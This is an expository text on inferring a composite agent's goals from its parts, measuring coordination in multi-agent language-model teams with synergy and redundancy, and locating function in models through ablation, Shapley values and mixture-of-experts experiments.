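The most dependable inference between levels is based on unanimity. If every member prefers one option to another, the whole should prefer it too. Equivalently, if the whole prefers one option to another, at least one member does. Economists use this inference when they test whether a household has several decision makers. It also holds for committees with vetoes and for geometric pools.

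Inferring the whole's goals from its parts' goals, or the reverse, fails for some composite agents. A company can choose a pay sacrifice that none of its employees wants. Two players with the same payoff can get stuck at an outcome that both consider worse than another available one, and an actor and a critic can together pursue a reward that neither has as its goal. An investigator should therefore first check whether the whole follows its members when they all agree. In a household, this means asking each person separately what they want and then watching what the household does. In an AI team, the investigator can give every component the same instruction on one point and see whether the team follows it.

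More detailed inferences need more evidence.

| Inference | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|
| From members' judgements to the group's | The procedure, and the members' judgements on every question it uses |
| From the group's judgement to its members' | Which propositions the group voted on, and how large a majority it required |
| From members' preferences to the whole's | Who has a veto, how far ahead the members plan, and whether they can make binding agreements |
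| From a refusal to swap to a conflict between members | A change that affects only the conflict, such as one member leaving |
| From members' probabilities to the whole's | The pooling rule and the weights |
| From the whole's probabilities to one member's | The pooling rule, the weights and the probabilities of every other member |

If this evidence isn't available, the investigator can still report what all the possible sets of members have in common. Suppose an outsider knows that Anna and Ben's household is a committee with vetoes, but has seen only its pizza choices. The outsider can infer that one member prefers mushroom to anchovy and another prefers the reverse, but not how many others live there or how strong any member's preferences are.

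## Measuring whether the parts act together

Knowing what each partner in a household wants doesn't show whether they act together. Suppose an observer has a weekly record of both partners' spending, and one tends to spend more when the other spends less. They may be taking turns with a shared budget, or they may ignore each other and get paid in alternate weeks. Information theory provides ways to measure how closely such records are related and in what way. Researchers now use these measures to ask whether a team of language models is more than a collection of separate models.

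### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable helps an observer predict another. For two variables X and Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers all combinations of values. Here p(x,y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the variables were independent. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

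Suppose Anna and Ben each go out on half of all evenings. If their choices are unrelated, the mutual information between them is 0 bits. If they always go out on the same evenings, it is 1 bit, and if they make the same choice 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits. It is also about 0.53 bits if they make opposite choices 90% of the time, so the measure detects taking turns as well as imitation. It doesn't show who influences whom, or whether both are responding to the weather.

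### Synergy and redundancy

Many staircases have a light switch at the top and another at the bottom, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. In logic, this is the exclusive-or of the two switches. If each switch is up or down at random, an observer learns nothing about the light from one switch but can tell from both whether it is on. Information that the parts provide only together is called synergy.

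Suppose two newspapers print the result of the same coin toss. Each carries 1 bit about the toss, and together they carry only 1 bit. Information that several parts each carry is called redundancy.

A pair can have both. Suppose each newspaper prints the result of the toss and the position of one switch, and the observer wants to know about the toss and the light.

| Case | First part alone | Second part alone | Both parts | Both minus the sum of the parts |
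|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two random bits | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both combined | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed separating these kinds of information. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the equations are:

- I(X₁;Y) = redundancy + information unique to X₁
- I(X₂;Y) = redundancy + information unique to X₂
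- I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundancy + both unique amounts + synergy

Subtracting the first two equations from the third shows that "whole minus sum of parts" equals synergy minus redundancy, so it can be zero even when a pair has a lot of both.

The score can also be negative in a well-coordinated group. Suppose eight rowers keep perfectly in time, so that any one rower's movement gives the same 1 bit about what the boat will do next. The whole crew also gives 1 bit, but the eight rowers' individual amounts add up to 8, so the score is −7. A negative score is not evidence against coordination. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) describes a proposal to subtract the union of the parts' information instead of their sum, so that anything they share is counted only once. This requires a way to measure what they share.

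### Disputes over the definition

The three equations contain four unknown quantities, so researchers have to define one separately. A common choice sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two parts' mutual information with the target. Other definitions give different amounts of synergy for the same system.

Suppose a safe opens only if two clerks both turn their keys, and each clerk independently does so half the time. Each clerk's action carries 0.311 bits about whether the safe opens, and both together carry 0.811 bits, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits. If we set redundancy to zero because the clerks act independently, synergy is 0.189 bits. Under the common definition, redundancy is 0.311 bits and synergy is 0.5 bits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes another measure: how much someone could reveal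 about the safe without revealing anything about either clerk alone. The most informative such message is whether the clerks did the same thing, which carries 0.311 bits about the safe.

Some definitions of synergy give a positive value even for people who have never met. Suppose that in many such pairs, each person chooses tea or coffee at random on Monday and repeats the choice on Tuesday. Monday's choices carry 2 bits about the pair of Tuesday's choices, 1 bit from each person. The common definition counts 1 bit as redundancy, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. Williams and Beer's original definition gives the same answer.

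*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that Williams and Beer's definition doesn't fully capture redundancy and proposed another. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, studied a definition based on decision theory and proved that it can't be extended to more than two parts without producing negative amounts. The dispute continues, and *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites inconsistency and impossibility results from 2025 and 2026. Riedl and Rosas conclude that no definition is best for every purpose, because some properties researchers want are incompatible. They recommend reporting results under at least two definitions.

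The number of separate quantities in a full decomposition grows so fast with the number of parts that the analysis is infeasible for six or more, so researchers usually analyse pairs and summarise the results. This can miss synergy altogether. For example, if a light depends on whether an odd number of three switches are up, no pair of switches carries any information about it.

### Ten language models guess a number

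*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten agents, all running GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. Agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. The only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is hard for agents that all choose their guesses the same way. Riedl's (2026) project page for *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* gives a target of 55 as an example. If every agent guesses 5, the total is 50, and if every agent then guesses 6, it is 60. The group can alternate between these totals forever. To reach 55, some agents must guess higher than others.

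Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the agents got the rules and an instruction to start from the midpoint of the remaining range and follow the feedback.
- Personas: each agent also got a character with a name, occupation and personality, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music.
- Personas and instruction: the agents were also told to consider what others might guess and to adapt their own guesses to complement the group.

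For the analysis, Riedl subtracted an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 55 and ten agents, a guess of 8 has a deviation of 2.5. Adding up the deviations gives the group error, which is how far the total was from the target. Riedl then classified each deviation and group error as "high" or "low".

### Three measures and two shuffles

The first measure, the practical criterion, is a whole-minus-sum score:

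S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Vₜ is the group error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's deviation in that round. The score is positive if the current group error predicts the next one better than the sum of the agents' separate predictions does.

The second measure, emergence capacity, is the synergy that two agents' current guesses carry about both agents' next guesses. Riedl calculated it for all 45 pairs in a group and took the median. This measure doesn't need a group-level variable.

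The third test, the coalition test, examines all 120 sets of three agents. It measures I₃, how much information the three agents' current guesses carry about the next group error, and G₃, how much more information the three carry than the best pair among them.

Even random records can produce positive values, so Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. There were two ways of shuffling:

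- A row shuffle redistributes each round's guesses among the agents at random. It preserves every group total but destroys any lasting roles, such as one agent always guessing high.
- A column shuffle disturbs the timing. Riedl's main text describes it as shifting agents' records in time so that each agent's own pattern survives. For the main tests, however, Riedl cut each game into blocks of two rounds and shuffled the blocks, moving all the agents together. This preserves who guessed what in the same round but breaks the sequence between blocks.

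If the real value is higher than nearly all of the shuffled values, the group has some structure that the shuffle destroyed. With the block shuffle, that structure isn't necessarily coordination, because the shuffle also disrupts each agent's own habits. Two agents who only follow their own habits, like the tea and coffee drinkers, could score above the shuffled level.

### What Riedl found

| Result | Plain | Personas | Personas and instruction |
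|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above the shuffled level | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Single groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| I₃ above the shuffled level | p = 0.974 | p = 0.846 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| G₃ | Slightly positive (p = 0.026) | About 0 | About 0 |

Riedl found signs of synergy in all three conditions, but only the groups with the extra instruction had a clearly predictable group error. In those groups, a third agent added almost nothing beyond the best pair. Riedl therefore attributes their stability to agents aligning with a common signal, which is mostly redundancy.

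A separate statistical test checked whether agents differed consistently from each other, for example because some always guessed higher. Such differences were more common with personas than without, and most common with the extra instruction. Riedl concludes that this instruction produced groups whose members had distinct roles and a shared direction.

The instruction did not clearly increase synergy. Riedl's project page describes emergence capacity as significantly elevated in this condition, but in the paper this condition has the smallest share of groups with significant results.

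### What the results support

On the practical criterion, only about 21 of the 600 groups (3.5%) were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 30 expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all the p-values with Fisher's method, which combines independent tests, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

These two results are compatible. If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant alone, but the pooled p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷. The pooled test is therefore evidence that these groups' records tend to differ from shuffled ones. It doesn't identify any particular group as coordinated, so an auditor with one team's logs could learn little from this measure. And if the shuffle removes something other than coordination, pooling 600 groups can make even a small resulting difference highly significant.

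Riedl tested this possibility by simulating agents that follow the feedback mechanically and don't coordinate, and removing their behaviour from the real records. The practical criterion remained significant across all groups together. Emergence capacity was less stable. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed only each agent's steady trend, emergence capacity was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not with the extra instruction (p = 0.991). With the mechanical agents as the baseline, it was significant only with the extra instruction (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the mechanical baseline stricter, but because the choice of baseline reverses the result, we can't tell from these data which condition had more synergy.

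Riedl also repeated the analysis with a different definition of redundancy, the smaller-of-two rule. The equations imply that this rule gives the largest possible estimate of synergy, because for given amounts of mutual information, every extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy. This contradicts Riedl's description of the rule as conservative on the grounds that it tends to overestimate redundancy.

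Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The extra instruction made the groups more predictable without detectably helping them win, so a high I₃ is not a sign of a better team. Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models, and these results don't clearly favour the instruction either. Qwen3 groups succeeded in 51% of plain games, 71% with personas, and 58% with both personas and the instruction. Qwen3 also needed an extra line telling it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering, because its agents could get stuck in reasoning loops.

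Riedl then looked for a link between synergy and success within the GPT-4.1 groups, using only the first ten rounds of each game. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their combination did (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs both a common direction and different contributions. However, Riedl randomized the prompts, not the levels of synergy, so something else, such as an easy target, may have affected both synergy and success.

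Riedl also estimated how much the extra instruction improved success by increasing synergy. The estimate was 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.07 and p = 0.053. Riedl calls this marginal in the main text and significant in the appendix. This result is a reason to run a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that synergy helped these groups succeed.

All of these results come from one game, designed so that identical strategies fail. They show that prompts can change a group's statistical structure in such a game, but not that personas or thinking about others would help a team write software. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) also points out that Riedl's agents knew they belonged to a group and had instructions to help it reach the target, so the study is not evidence that models coordinate when nobody asks them to.

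### How measurements of coordination go wrong

Agents can appear coordinated because they share an input. All ten agents in the guessing game receive the same feedback, so if each lowers its guess after "too high", their guesses fall together even if no agent considers the others. An investigator can check for this by replaying one group's feedback to ten separate agents whose guesses affect nothing. If these agents score as high as a real group, the shared feedback explains the score.

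Copies of one model can also share a preference. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed identical agents on a grid and repeatedly asked each one whether it would like to be "yes" or "no", given the states of its four neighbours. The analysis fits the equation

log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk)

where k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours. J measures the neighbours' influence, and h measures the model's own preference. For Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest randomness setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. By this equation, an agent with four "no" neighbours still answers "yes" about 94% of the time. Without its own preference, it would do so only about 6% of the time.

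In all three models that De Nobili tested, the agents' own preference outweighed the influence of their neighbours. When De Nobili swapped the two words throughout the experiment, the group settled on the opposite state for two of the models, which shows that those agents were following the word. When such a preference dominates, agreement among many copies is no better evidence than getting the same answer from one copy many times.

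Short records make unrelated parts look related. If two people each toss a fair coin twice, there is a one-in-four chance that both get one head and one tail. Their records then either match perfectly or are perfectly opposite, so the estimated mutual information is 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so it averages 0.25 bits when the true value is 0. Riedl's pairs of agents have 16 possible combinations of current and next states, but a ten-round game provides only nine transitions. The error usually shows up when shuffled records give estimates almost as high as real ones, or when the estimate falls as the record gets longer.

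Record length can also depend on the outcome. Riedl's games end when a group succeeds, so unsuccessful groups leave more data and have more time to develop patterns. Riedl therefore repeated the practical test using only the first ten rounds, and the result was significant only for groups with the extra instruction (p = 0.028).

A badly chosen group-level variable can produce a high score without coordination or hide coordination that exists. Suppose an investigator describes an AI team by the number of messages it has sent so far. The current count predicts the next count very well, while the content of any one agent's latest message is a poor predictor of the next count, so the whole-minus-sum score is high even if the team works together badly. Riedl and Rosas warn that when the parts' contributions are close to zero, a positive score reflects the chosen variable rather than synergy.

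If two partners adjust to each other so well that their total spending never changes, the score is zero even though they coordinate perfectly, because a constant total leaves nothing to predict. The investigator can detect both problems by checking how much the variable changes and how predictable it is on its own, and by trying another variable, such as the difference between the partners' spending.

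### Measuring reactions directly

Some researchers avoid the disputes over synergy by measuring how parts respond. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) proposes the "coupling gain", how far an agent moves its stated opinion towards a neighbour's. In a further test, investigators disturb the group to distinguish opinions that agents reached by averaging from opinions that the model already tended to produce. They have to measure the gain in the kind of interaction they are studying, because an agent's response to one neighbour may not predict its response to several.

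*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared several language models with people in a guessing game like Riedl's. Groups of 2 to 17 players played at most 15 rounds per game. In half the games, the feedback also gave the size of the error.

With this fuller feedback, people did better at every group size, while the models benefited inconsistently. The researchers measured how much each group changed its total in response to an error, as a slope where −1 would correct the error exactly. People averaged −0.767 and the models −1.386. At these averages, a human group that was 100 too high would next be about 23 too high, while a group of models would be about 39 too low.

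People also kept their guesses more often than language models did. In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players who had to adjust to each other. No language model did this. Telling the models to develop consistent roles and adapt to the group didn't systematically improve their results in groups of two or three, and most models took longer. This doesn't directly contradict Riedl, whose groups were larger and whose instruction didn't significantly improve success either.

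Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to repeat its previous guess more often. The untrained model almost always changed its guess, and the final version almost never did. Groups using intermediate versions often solved more games than groups using the untrained or final version. If every agent changes its guess, the group tends to overshoot, and if none does, the total stays wrong.

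These measures are easy to interpret because the guesses are numbers and the size of an ideal correction is known. Teams that exchange text are harder to study. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) notes that the investigator must first decide how to represent the messages, for example as words or as points in a space of meanings, and that mutual information is hard to estimate when messages have so many possible values. Sorting messages into a few categories, such as agreeing, objecting and proposing something new, makes the calculation feasible, but the result misses any coordination those categories don't capture.

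## Finding out what each part does by disturbing it

Records of an undisturbed system can show that its parts' behaviour is related, but not what the system would do without one of them. To find that out, an investigator has to disturb the system. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the system into parts.
2. Disturb one part at a time, by removing it, replacing it or changing its input, and leave the rest alone.
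3. Compare the effects on several tasks, and write an account of what each part does.
4. Use the account to predict the result of a disturbance that nobody has tried, and then try it.

Suppose a restaurant serves everything except dessert on the evening its pastry cook is away. The obvious explanation is that the cook makes the desserts, but a supplier might make them and the cook might have the only key to the freezer. To find out which, the investigator can ask the cook to stay away for another evening but leave the key behind.

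### Where to divide a system

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains why this procedure works for so many systems. Its example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between the cubicles in each room insulate poorly. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at one temperature.

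Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable, because interactions are strong within its parts and weak but not negligible between them. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior, so after the first few hours one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperature.

The two timescales can be far apart. Suppose there are two rooms with two cubicles each. Each cubicle exchanges heat with the other cubicle in its room at a rate of 1 per hour for each degree of difference, and with one cubicle in the other room at a rate of 0.01. The temperature difference between two cubicles in a room shrinks roughly as e^(−2t), where t is the time in hours, and the difference between the rooms shrinks as e^(−0.02t). After three hours, about 0.2% of the difference within a room remains, compared with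 94% of the difference between the rooms, which takes more than a week to fall to 2%.

What an investigator can learn from disturbing a part depends on when they take measurements. If someone puts a heater in one cubicle, readings taken a few hours later show which cubicles share a room with it, but readings taken two weeks later show only that the building is warmer.

Organisations often have this structure, since people in the same department usually deal with each other more than with outsiders. Simon notes an exception in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most industries. He also admits that complex systems without it "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding". Nearly decomposable systems may therefore seem more common than they are, because they are the ones people manage to study.

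### When a task belongs to no single part

In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson separate two steps that are easy to confuse. Decomposition identifies the components of a system, and localisation assigns particular tasks to particular components. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* quotes a passage in which they stress that anyone who pursues these steps imposes an assumption on the system.

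The assumption can fail because the parts interact too strongly to have separate jobs, or because the behaviour comes from how they are organised. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. No single car produces the jam, and removing any one changes little.

Philosophers disagree about how often this happens in biology. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience contains explanations that use neither localization nor decomposition. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends the study of isolated parts. It argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to expect of pathways, and that nobody has established that pathways have the kind of emergent behaviour that would undermine this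 approach. An investigator doesn't have to settle this dispute in advance, because an account that assigns separate jobs to parts that have none should fail to predict the effects of new disturbances.

A related mistake is to treat a relation between parts as a property of one part. *Reductionist research strategies and their biases* puts this mistake first in its summary of a list by the philosopher William Wimsatt. Whether a key opens a door, for instance, depends as much on the lock as on the key. In a household, one partner may be "the careful one" only by comparison with the other.

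### What damage to a part can show

Neuropsychologists infer the functions of brain regions from what people can no longer do after an injury. Suppose a patient with damage to region A recognises only 40% of familiar faces but still reads 95% of words. This pattern, called a single dissociation, suggests that region A serves face recognition. But recognising faces may be harder than reading, in which case any general loss of capacity would affect it first.

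Now suppose another patient, with damage to region B, reads only 40% of words but recognises 95% of faces. The two patients together form a double dissociation. Differences in difficulty can't explain it, because faces would have to be both harder and easier than words.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that each task has its own part. An oven with a weak heating element spoils pizza, which needs high heat, but bakes good meringues, which need low heat. An oven whose thermostat never switches off burns meringues but bakes good pizza. Yet neither part is specific to one dish, because the two parts together control the oven's temperature.

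Researchers also learn little about how a part works by damaging it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage. Those with no proper picture all have damage to the video card, so the card is necessary for the picture, but she still doesn't know how it produces one. The neuroscientist Steve Fleming, quoted in NOI Group's *Ed Yong in The Atlantic*, recalls being warned as a student that if a radio whistles after someone removes a part, it doesn't follow that the part's function was to stop the whistling.

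### Testing the methods on a known chip

Investigators can't check their conclusions about a brain against a known answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, activates the circuits that carry it out, such as an adder, and stores the result. The simulation covered all 3,510 transistors as the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

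| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Removing single transistors | 1,565 removals had no effect, and 1,560 stopped all three games | Transistors serve simple operations such as addition, not particular games |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relations for a few transistors | The five transistors shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
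| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that differed by region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past to predict another's activity | Influence from the registers on the accumulator, but none in the other direction in Pitfall | Each influences the other |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they say little about how the chip computes |

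Each of the remaining 385 or so transistors was necessary for only one or two games. Such a transistor belongs to a simple circuit that one game needs at start-up and another doesn't, but a neuroscientist who didn't know the chip might have concluded that it was specifically for Donkey Kong. Several methods found real structure, but none revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and storing.

In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster calls the article controversial. An obvious objection is that a brain isn't a processor. Jonas and Kording agree, noting that brains are analogue, slower, far more parallel and the product of evolution. But they reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one type of transistor, has no randomness and gives the experimenter complete access. The objection also fits poorly with the large brain projects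 that, according to *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), assume the brain is like a supercomputer.

The choice of parts and tasks is a bigger weakness. A single transistor is tiny, while starting a game is a large task that uses most of the chip's functions. Jonas and Kording accept that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, and that removing larger pieces, such as the separate graphics chip, might give a rough map of functions. They don't think such a map would amount to understanding. *neuroscience needs behavior* takes the result as a reason to doubt that studying the processor is the best way to find the processes behind behaviour. The lesson for someone studying a firm or an AI team is to use tasks that each need as few functions as possible, and to record how the system fails as well as whether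 it does.

### Two parts and four experiments

Removing one part at a time can mislead even in a system of two parts. Suppose either Anna or Ben can collect their child from school, but their joint mortgage application needs both signatures. The table gives the chance of success at each task with each combination of people.

| | School run | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% |
| Anna alone | 100% | 0% |
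| Ben alone | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Loss from removing Anna | 0 | 100 |
| Loss from removing Ben | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two losses | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |

If we judge responsibility by removing one partner at a time, neither partner is responsible for the school run, and each is fully responsible for the mortgage. The losses add up to 0% for the school run and 200% for the mortgage, although the total to be explained is 100% in both cases.

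The Shapley value, from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. It adds the parts one by one, records how much success rises when each part joins, and averages over all possible orders. If v(S) is the success of a set S of parts, and there are n parts in total, the value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. With two parts it reduces to

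φ(Anna) = ½ [ v(Anna) − v(nobody) ] + ½ [ v(both) − v(Ben) ]

For the school run, this is ½(100 − 0) + ½(100 − 100) = 50. For the mortgage, it is ½(0 − 0) + ½(100 − 0) = 50. Ben's value is also 50 in each case, so the two values add up to 100.

The most useful fact about this household is that the partners can replace each other on the school run but not on the mortgage, and the equal values don't show it. A third task, in which each partner independently does half the work, would also give 50 and 50. To tell the three tasks apart, the investigator can take the loss from removing both partners and subtract the loss from removing each one alone. The result is +100 for the school run, −100 for the mortgage and 0 for the independent work. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of difference to find hidden backups in language models.

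A part's Shapley value also depends on what else the investigator counts as a part. If a grandmother can collect the child too, Anna's value falls to 33, although nothing about Anna has changed. The value doesn't show how a part contributes or whether it would contribute to another task. Calculating it exactly requires testing every combination of parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty parts need 1,048,576 experiments, so investigators usually have to estimate the value from a sample of combinations.

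### Do experts in language models have specialities?

Language models suit this kind of experiment because an investigator can switch off a part, run the same text again and then restore the part. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which seems to divide the labour in advance. In these models, a layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them.

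Observation suggests that experts have narrow specialities. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes one expert for Java, another for web design and a third for geometry. It gave another language model short descriptions of the features that dominate each expert, and the model judged that 86.7% of those for the Java expert concerned Java. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) instead attributes such patterns to the router, which works on the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Tokens with similar lists therefore go to the same experts, whether or not those experts handle them better.

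*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tried to show that the labels describe real effects. It tested 30 experts from the small model OLMoE on sentences generated from each label, in which the expert should promote a particular word. In most cases the expert was either the largest contributor to that word in its layer or among the top eight. But only eight of the 64 experts in each layer are active for any token, so every active expert that favours the word at all is in the top eight. Only ranking first is strong evidence that the expert promotes the word, and even that doesn't show how the output would change if the expert were removed.

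Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed groups of experts from Command A+, a model with 128 experts per layer. They defined six groups, each made up of 16 experts that the router used unusually often for one kind of text, and fixed their predictions before removing anything. A group counted as a selective module if removing it hurt performance on its own kind of text more than removing 16 random experts did, and if the drop on every other kind was at most a third of the drop on its own.

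Damage was measured in nats. A rise of 1 nat means the model gives the correct token about 37% of the probability it gave before, on a geometric average.

| Group | Damage to its own text | Threshold from random removals | Worst damage elsewhere | Passes on the raw figures | Passes after allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 | Yes, barely | No |
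| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 | No | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 | No, barely | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No | No |

Only the Arabic group is clearly selective. Whether the others are depends on the measurement. Without the mathematics group, the model's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a general one, so the group isn't selective by this measure. The mathematics test had only 25 problems, so the 16-point fall is a difference of four problems. Without the code group, the model was much worse at predicting text about code, but solved as many of 60 programming problems as before. Salomone and colleagues ran the same routing analysis on another model, Qwen3, and found the separate groups that earlier work had reported, so the weak separation in Command A+ isn't simply a failure of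 their method.

How often the router uses an expert is a poor predictor of what removing that expert would do. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ranked the active experts in three models by four such statistics, including frequency of use. They compared the damage from removing the highest-ranked expert at 200 positions in a text with the damage from removing the lowest-ranked one. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more damage, in any model or layer.

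They also found a reason. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that they tested, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, so the correct token kept about 92% of its probability. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431 nats, and the token kept about 65%. Most experts in the earlier layers can cover for one another, so removing them one at a time will make hardly any of them appear to matter.

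Swapping experts gives similar results. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced selected experts with ones the router had ranked just below the cutoff. When the top-ranked expert was kept, the layer's output stayed very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.949 (1 means the same direction). *UniPool* (2026) reports that choosing experts at random in a single deep layer reduces accuracy only slightly.

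An expert that is dispensable on average can still matter for a particular sentence. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing a single expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) removed small sets of experts linked to one factual question. The model often could no longer answer correctly, and this happened much more often than after random removals.

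Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, forced tokens towards chosen experts instead of removing experts. In computer code, a colon often comes before a data type, such as "float". When they steered these colons towards the experts that usually handle colons in clock times, the share of digits in the model's output rose from 9% to 79%. With random experts, it was 2%. Steering neutral English sentences towards experts for Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as with random experts, but their probability stayed below 1% and the text hardly changed.

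Part of this difference seems to arise because once the model has written a digit, more digits become likely. Steering only the first four tokens still produced 60% digits. Steering also raised the chosen expert's share of its layer's output to about 96%, when even a top-ranked expert normally contributes about 42%. At 42%, the effect on religious words was smaller, and at an equal share of one eighth it disappeared. Pushing a part far beyond its normal range shows what it can do, which may be more than it usually does.

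### Parts that make up for a missing one

Removing a part can also mislead, because the other parts change what they do in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one of a language model's attention layers, which carry information between positions in a text, another layer compensated. Each attention layer consists of several units called heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation over a million tokens after removing single heads, and found that it was incomplete.

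The best-studied case is a task for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. But when researchers remove all three, the model's preference for the right name falls only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

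A backup that does nothing until the main heads fail looks exactly like a useless head in the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore measure the effect of removing each head with the main heads present and again with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they removed three other heads instead of the main ones, causing similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups. The method requires the investigator to know which main heads to remove.

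Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups switch on at all. They studied four models judging whether statements are true. In each, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers weakened the signal in these neurons by degrees and measured what other units contributed. Most followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the main signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when the signal is reversed. "Own" is what the unit contributes without the main signal, and γ is its fixed response to that signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the unit contributes −2 normally, 1 when the signal is gone, and 4 when it is reversed. Someone who saw only the normal and reversed cases would think the unit had switched from opposing to helping, but it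 follows the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

Lines fitted to the results at three strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths, with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switches on would have given a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 units that the main signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test also followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

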